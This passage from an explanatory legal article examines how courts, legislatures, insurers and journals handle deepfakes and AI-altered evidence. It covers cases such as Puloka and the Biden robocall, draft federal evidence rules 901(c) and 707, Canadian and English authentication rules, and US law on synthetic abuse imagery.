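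Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that the obvious concern is what happens when the technology improves and such warning signs disappear. Her concern is well founded, since Hany Farid has said that he now fails his own tests at telling real material from AI creations by eye, and a court that relies on stiff faces will catch only the less convincing fakes.

### Genuine recordings called fake

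People also call genuine recordings fake, and others sometimes believe them. In 2021 a Pennsylvania district attorney held a press conference to publicise the claim that a mother had made deepfakes of teenagers on her daughter's cheerleading team. One girl said on television that someone had manipulated a video that seemed to show her vaping. Gizmodo reports that several deepfake experts thought the video was too intricate for the most advanced AI models of the time. According to court documents Gizmodo obtained, another teenager who was at the sleepover where it was filmed had told the district attorney on the day of the press conference that the video was real.

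The experts' argument rested on what software could do in 2021, so it would help very little with a video made today. The account from the other teenager, who was in the house, would be just as useful now.

Companies can raise the same doubt. In 2023, plaintiffs suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to use recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about the car's driving software. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the statements were genuine because, they said, Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. Such questioning is usually the quickest way to test a claim that a recording was fabricated, if the person in it is alive and available.

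The benefit that liars gain from public awareness of deepfakes is called the *liar's dividend*. US courts already have some ways to limit it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

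*Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, covers both fabricated evidence that a court takes for genuine and genuine evidence that a party calls fabricated. It proposes that judges require the parties to raise these issues at pretrial conferences, so that both sides have time to get documents and hire experts before a hearing. The judge would then apply Rule 403, which lets a court exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The article cites research suggesting that false information continues to influence people even after a correction, so a juror who knows a video is probably fake may still be swayed by it.

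An early conference would also be a good time to make the challenging party say whether it alleges that the recording was edited or that it is wholly synthetic, because the two allegations require different searches. If the party alleges editing, the parties need the original, the device and perhaps the editing program's files. If it alleges a wholly synthetic recording, they need to look for accounts with generation services, other recordings of the event, and people who were there.

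### An enhanced video in Washington State

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), everyone agreed that part of the video was new. Joshua Puloka, charged with murder over a shooting outside a bar, wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. A prosecution expert testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

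The judge excluded the enhanced video because he found that forensic video analysts had not accepted the method used to make it. In Washington, a party offering evidence based on a new scientific technique has to show that experts in the field accept the technique. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, reports that the judge was also concerned that the enhanced version's depiction of events would capture the jury's attention.

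The defence lost relatively little evidence when the court excluded the enhanced video, since a jury could still watch the original. The slow-motion video in the Kansas case spread the recorded frames over more time, whereas an AI enlarger computes new detail that the camera did not record. In a fight filmed from far away, that detail could include the position of a hand.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel discusses *Puloka* alongside the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, where lawyers argued over whether zooming in on a video adds something to it. The firm concludes that courts are improvising and may reach inconsistent results. Ordinary zooming only blends existing pixels, so it cannot add a new object, though it can make an indistinct shape look more definite than it was.

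### The draft federal rule on AI fabrication

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). It would apply when a party claims that generative AI has fabricated an item "in whole or in part". Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the text, which has two steps:

1. The party who challenges the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. Calling it a deepfake is not enough.
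2. If the challenger does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The second step would change the ordinary rule, under which a judge who thinks a video is probably fake should still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Under the draft, that judge would exclude it. A witness's testimony is normally enough, but according to the committee's note it usually would not be at this step, because someone who knows the person or place may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. A challenger would also have to give notice before trial, unless the court excuses it.

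The phrase "in whole or in part" means that a challenger need not decide whether a recording is wholly synthetic or a genuine one edited with AI. The draft covers both a speech that nobody gave and a genuine speech with one cloned word. But it covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it leaves out recordings that are just as misleading but were faked by other means.

| What the challenger alleges | Would draft Rule 901(c) apply? |
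|---|---|
| Software made the whole recording | Yes |
| Someone inserted a cloned word or a generated object | Yes |
| Someone passed a genuine photograph through a model, without changing the scene | Unclear, because every pixel is new but the content may be true |
| Someone cut out a word, joined real phrases or pasted in part of another photograph | No, if no generative model was used |
| People staged the scene for the camera | No |

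If an examiner cannot tell AI from manual editing, the judge would not know which standard to use. Catalin Grigoras's opinion on the Pikesville recording left both possibilities open. The clip was inauthentic either way, but the draft covers it only if AI was involved.

Re-rendered photographs create a different risk, because many detectors respond to any picture that has been through a model's decoder. A flag on a truthful but AI-sharpened photograph might persuade a judge that the challenger has met the first step, and the proponent would then have to meet the higher standard. A judge could avoid this by asking for evidence that the content is false, since the committee describes its target as an "inauthentic item", but the draft does not define "fabricated".

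It also does not explain how to treat a recording that is genuine except for one part. It makes "the item" admissible only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. A proponent could perhaps offer only the undisputed part, or claim no more than that part proves. Without such an option, a court could exclude a photograph because of one false object, even if nobody disputes the rest.

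### Rule 707 and the status of both drafts

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party acknowledges is AI output and offers without an expert. It is not meant for a deepfake presented as a real recording. But it could well apply to a detector's score, for example if a party had an office assistant upload the disputed picture to the detector and then offered the printout in court.

Expert testimony in federal courts must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The latest draft of Rule 707 would hold AI output to the same standard. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. In its note, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data was representative, whether anyone validated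 the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators tested it.

Many detectors would do poorly on those questions. For example, UniFD's results on older generators would be a poor reason to trust it on a picture from a recent one. According to the note, courts should also usually reject output from a process that nobody can explain, although validation studies showing a low error rate may overcome the problem. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a detector in testimony.

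The committee released an earlier version of Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet.

It also decided that a deepfake amendment was not warranted for now, but kept Rule 901(c) as a draft it could put forward quickly. One reason was a survey of federal judges in which only fifteen reported having dealt with deepfake issues. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) mentions a survey of nearly 1,000 judges; if it is the same one, the fifteen are about 1.5% of them. The figure reflects only the issues judges noticed, and as Hazlett points out about Canada,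 a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects.

The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, suggested also asking whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Neither draft can take effect in 2026, because each would need public comment and the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress would then have time to object. For now, federal judges have to decide deepfake claims under the existing rules.

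### Canada and England

Canadian courts have heard few cases about deepfakes. According to Mach, no reported civil ruling had addressed an attempt to use deepfake evidence by late October 2026. The known cases were mostly criminal ones in which a party claimed that credible evidence was fabricated.

Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that existing law doesn't fit current technology. The Canada Evidence Act presumes the integrity of a system that recorded or stored an electronic document if the system was working properly at the time. Friedman argues that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. A separate provision requires the party offering the document to support the claim that it is what it purports to be.

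The presumption is therefore more useful against a claim that a recording was edited than against a claim that it was generated. If a shop's video recorder was working normally, that is some evidence that the footage has not changed since the recorder stored it. But a working phone stores a generated picture just as faithfully as a photograph, so the fact that it works is no evidence that a camera recorded the scene. That question falls under the separate requirement to show authenticity, which is about as easy to meet as the American one. Friedman describes a court that asks whether the item is technically a photograph, admits it, and then decides what weight to give it.

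Criminal courts in England and Wales also set a low threshold. In *R v Robson* (1972), the judge held that the prosecution had to make out a prima facie case that the disputed tape recordings were original, with evidence of their provenance and history. The jury would then decide whether the recordings were genuine.

In civil cases there, a party is taken to admit that a document the other side has disclosed, including a photograph or recording, is authentic unless it serves notice requiring proof at trial. Serving notice requires no evidence of fabrication, so it is easier than making the showing under draft Rule 901(c), but it gives both sides a similar warning to preserve the original and find the witnesses.

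### Offences that depend on how a file was made

The fraudulent use of deepfakes has been a felony in New Hampshire since January 2025. The statute covers media in which a person's face, body or voice has been "digitally altered" so that they appear, for example, to say something they never said. The accused must also have acted for a purpose such as embarrassing, harassing or defaming that person.

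That wording most naturally fits an edited recording. A prosecutor with a wholly synthetic clip would have to argue that creating a voice from nothing counts as altering it. A court might well agree, since the definition also describes the false impression that results.

The first person charged was Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that he had posted a video from a police officer's body camera, and that prosecutors alleged the officer's voice had been digitally manipulated. The officer is heard asking why Cole had taken off up a hill, then telling him that he is the best at what he does and that his videos are enjoyable to watch. If the allegation is right, the camera recorded the pictures but not all of the sound.

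This is the easier kind of falsification to prove, because the police had the body camera's original footage. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun that the legislature had not intended the statute to apply to her client's conduct, and that the US and New Hampshire constitutions protected the video as satire or parody. In September 2026 a jury acquitted Cole of both felony charges, according to Martin in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. The verdict does not establish whether anyone altered the voice, because the prosecution also had to prove Cole's knowledge and purpose, and failing to prove any one element would have been enough for an acquittal.

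An earlier trial in the same county concerned a wholly synthetic voice. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters got calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice that told them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steven Kramer testified that he had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording, as CBS News reported. His testimony established how the clip was made without any analysis of the sound. The charges were for suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate, so splicing the message from real speeches instead would have made little difference. The jury acquitted Kramer in 2025.

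US law on sexual abuse images of children depends much more heavily on whether a recording shows a real child. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the constitution's protection of speech does not cover such images, largely because making them harms the children shown. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. It reasoned that images made without real children record no crime and that their production creates no victims.

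The government argued that it needed the ban because experts might be unable to tell real images from computer-generated ones, so offenders could escape by claiming that no child existed. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. It also doubted that the government could make a defendant prove that an image showed no real child.

The 2002 decision left in place a separate provision on pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Later rulings have kept this distinction between altered and invented images.

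| How the image came about | US legal position |
|---|---|
| A camera recorded the abuse of a real child | The constitution does not protect it, and making, sharing or possessing it is a crime |
| Someone altered a picture so that it shows an identifiable real child | A federal ban applies, and appeals courts have upheld it in cases such as *Doe v. Boland* (2012) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020) |
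| Software made the image and it depicts no real child | The state cannot ban it merely for looking real, but obscenity law can still apply |

Congress responded to *Ashcroft* in 2003 by defining child pornography to include computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor, while allowing defendants to show that nobody used an actual child to produce them. It also created an offence for obscene images of minors that applies even if the minor does not exist. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on offering or requesting child pornography because the ban applies only when the speaker believes the material shows real children or wants others to believe it does.

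The law on possessing wholly invented images is less settled. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, relying on a 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let charges of producing and transferring such images proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

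When a charge requires that the material show a real child, the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors need not call an expert, reasoning that juries could still tell real images from virtual ones. Other appeals courts took a similar view in the same decade. That reasoning is weaker now that people often fail to recognise generated pictures. The best proof usually comes from investigators who have identified the child.

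A detector's "synthetic" result cannot rule out that a real child was abused, because someone may have made the image by passing a photograph of the abuse through a generative model.

Some newer offences do not depend on whether a forged image was edited or wholly synthetic. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers genuine images and "digital forgeries", which include both altered photographs and AI-generated images, provided that a reasonable person could not distinguish them from genuine ones. The examiner may still need to help decide whether an image is genuine or forged, because the act has separate provisions for the two, but need not determine which kind of forgery it is.

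### Insurance claims and research images

Insurers face both edited and wholly synthetic evidence, without a judge to set the rules in advance. In 2024 Allianz UK reported that the use of apps to distort real images, videos and documents in claims rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. For example, a claimant might add a dent to a picture of an undamaged car.

Duplicates are often the best evidence of such an edit. An insurer can search its earlier claims and the web for the same photograph, and a soft hash will find copies that someone has resized or compressed. If the search turns up a sales listing that shows the car without the dent, the insurer can see the change by comparing the pictures. The same search also exposes a claimant who reuses an old picture of real damage.

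A generated picture of a damaged car has no earlier copy for the search to find, so a search that finds nothing is slight evidence against editing and almost no evidence against generation. The insurer has to ask instead for evidence that should be available after a real loss, such as the car itself, the purchase record or new photographs from angles the insurer chooses. An assessor who inspects the car can answer allegations of both editing and generation. Inspection is harder when the claim is for a stolen bracelet or a ruined sofa that has already been thrown away. Even a genuine photograph proves only that the damage existed, not how or when it happened, as the allegedly staged car crashes in Queens illustrate.

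Science journals have relied on duplicates for longer. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang inspected 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye and found problematic figures in 3.8%. At least half of those papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation. Many of the images in such disputes are Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. A band copied to represent a different experiment has the same irregular edges as the original, and rotating or stretching it seldom hides the match.

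A generative model can produce a new band each time, so screening for duplicates may find nothing in a figure from an experiment that never took place. A journal or university that suspects this has to ask for the uncropped scan, the original scanner file, the laboratory notebook, and perhaps a repeat of the experiment.

US regulations on research misconduct distinguish fabrication from falsification. *Fabrication* is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. *Falsification* includes manipulating research materials, or changing or omitting data, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. An invented blot is normally fabrication, and a real blot with one band removed is falsification. Both count as misconduct, so an investigator who is sure that a figure is false can reach a finding without knowing which of the two occurred.

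The regulations also let missing records count against a researcher who intentionally or knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or who claims to have them but refuses to provide them. This rule is most useful against edited images, because an original scan once existed. If there was never an experiment, there may be no records to destroy, and the researcher can claim to have lost them innocently. The institution then has to look for other evidence that the work was done, such as antibody orders, scanner bookings and colleagues who saw the experiment.
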